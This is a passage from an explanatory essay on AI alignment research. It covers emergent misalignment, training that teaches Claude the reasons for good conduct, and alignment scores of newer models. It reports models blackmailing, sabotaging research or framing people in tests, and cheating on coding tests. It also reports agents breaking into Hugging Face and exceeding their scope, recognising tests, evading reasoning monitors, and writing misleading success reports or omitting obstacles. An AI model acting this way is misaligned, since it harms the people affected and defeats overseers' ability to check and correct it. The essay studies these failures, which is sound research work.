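Researchers at OpenAI offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Inside the affected models, they found a pattern of activity associated with toxic characters in the training text. The models behaved worse when the researchers strengthened this pattern and better when they weakened it. Training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. On this account, the narrow training changes the kind of character the model plays without removing its knowledge of right and wrong.

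An experiment by Kutasov and colleagues fits this explanation. In a test that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved significantly more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. The weights, and so the model's underlying ability, were the same under either name. The researchers think that under another name the model reverted to behaving like the AI characters in the text it first learned from, many of which come from science fiction.

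Emergent misalignment makes small cheats more dangerous in a self-improving system. Suppose the coding agent retrains itself on its highest-scoring patches, and some of them pass only because they detect the test and print the expected result. The agent could learn to cheat on tests, and it might also become more inclined to cheat in other situations.

### Teaching the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to find training that would improve Claude's conduct just as broadly. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three fictional tests, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained copies of the model on different material. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads:

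| Training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advising people on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second and third rows, the AI in the examples always did the right thing. Only the quality of its explanation differed, and this accounted for most of the change in the result. As with the insecure code, the model learned something different from the same outward act when the examples implied different motives.

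Training on the advice in the last row worked with a twenty-eighth of the data, although the advice was much less like the tests. In the advice examples, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only talked about it, while in the tests the AI could act. The model trained on advice also did better in a separate automated audit of its behaviour. Training on cases like the tests reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not in separate audits, which made the tests less useful as a warning. Anthropic had used such training for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with revised methods.

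Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice itself. It drafted each answer, then revised it to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without the revision step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, almost as often as with no training. A model that blackmailed people in tests could therefore write advice good enough to train itself out of doing so, provided it had a written standard to work from.

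This resembles one round of a self-improvement loop for conduct, and it worked because the model was already better at applying moral principles than at acting on them. But people had written those principles. Without them, the model's judgement was less reliable, and so was the automatic scorer that Anthropic used in training at the time. When the researchers let that scorer choose which examples to keep, the result was worse than the 15% in the table. They think the scorer, like Claude, was poor at judging how an AI should act in these situations.

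### How far good conduct spreads

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. The best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was about blackmail. In a separate experiment on smaller models, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

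OpenAI had less success with a similar idea. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same in realistic chats and agent tasks as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. The documents about badly behaved AI did worsen behaviour in situations similar to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so the results don't contradict each other, but they make it risky to assume that Anthropic's method would work elsewhere.

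Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* had shown seven months earlier that some training generalises well. The two sources together suggest that developers can sometimes train good conduct that carries over to new situations but can't yet do so reliably.

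That seems odd given emergent misalignment, where a narrow fault spread easily. It may be because good behaviour in a test has many possible explanations. An AI that declines to blackmail someone may be honest, or may only have learned to leave compromising emails alone. Code that secretly endangers its user is harder to explain without a bad motive. Training that includes the reasons for good behaviour rules out more of the narrow explanations, which would account for the large drop in the table.

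### Newer models and their scores

After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a test to see whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is very hard or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, without the safeguards used in the company's products, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases and the more capable GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

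*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, replies that Astra may have recognised the test, and that a model that only pretended to behave well could pass many of OpenAI's published tests. Even if the improvement is real, it may be the result of targeted training, because OpenAI had a strong reason after the break-in to train its next model not to repeat it.

The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more capable than GPT-6 Astra but scored about the same on most alignment tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work and 9 points higher on a test of scientific work. In simulated office work, it took fewer improper actions but more often failed to mention obstacles it had met. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that the model also showed more signs of knowing when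 it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that equal alignment scores amount to losing ground, because tests become more misleading and the challenge grows as models become more capable.

It is unclear which way a model's awareness of being tested distorts the result. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what an evaluator wants. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved well only when they thought they were being tested. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the scores are of some use, at least for comparing models.

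Anthropic found a clearer improvement when it investigated incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems. Biased reasoning had become less common in successive models, which Anthropic tentatively attributes to changes in training rather than greater capability. It acknowledges that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

Experts disagree about how well today's models behave overall. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, considers most of them "pretty well aligned". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he names Claude 3 Opus as his favourite, although it dates from early 2024 and later models had far surpassed it in ability. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* takes the opposite view, based on models' work on difficult tasks. Models sometimes wrote reports that convinced AI reviewers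 they had achieved something when they had not, occasionally even when the reviewers had been told to look for that kind of cheating. Greater ability may make this fault worse, because a more skilful writer can produce a more convincing report.

### Whether ability or training explains good conduct

One reading of these results is that capability gives a model an understanding of morality that training can draw on. Claude Sonnet 4 could hardly have written useful advice without such an understanding, and 3 million tokens are far too few to teach ethics from nothing. If this is right, more capable models should need less training to behave well, or should apply what they learn more widely. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models, so they have no systematic evidence on this. They acknowledge that their methods might become less effective as models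 improve.

The other reading is that conduct depends mainly on what developers train models to do. This would explain why Claude Opus 4 behaved worse than a smaller model in the same family, why training on insecure code could worsen GPT-4o's conduct, and why GPT-6.2 Astra improved in ability but not on most alignment scores. Both readings could be true, because a model may need ability to understand good conduct and training to act on that understanding. The evidence is stronger for the role of training, since several experiments changed a model's conduct by changing only its training, while none tested the effect of changing ability alone.

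Such an experiment would give several models of different ability the same training in values, then compare them in situations they couldn't recognise as tests. Comparing ordinary releases can't replace it, because developers change both ability and training in values at once and correct the problems they find. For example, while testing the GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI noticed that they had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, and adjusted when the models refuse. Scores that stay level from one model to the next may therefore reflect a good deal of corrective work. A system that improved itself without repeating that work might not get the same scores.
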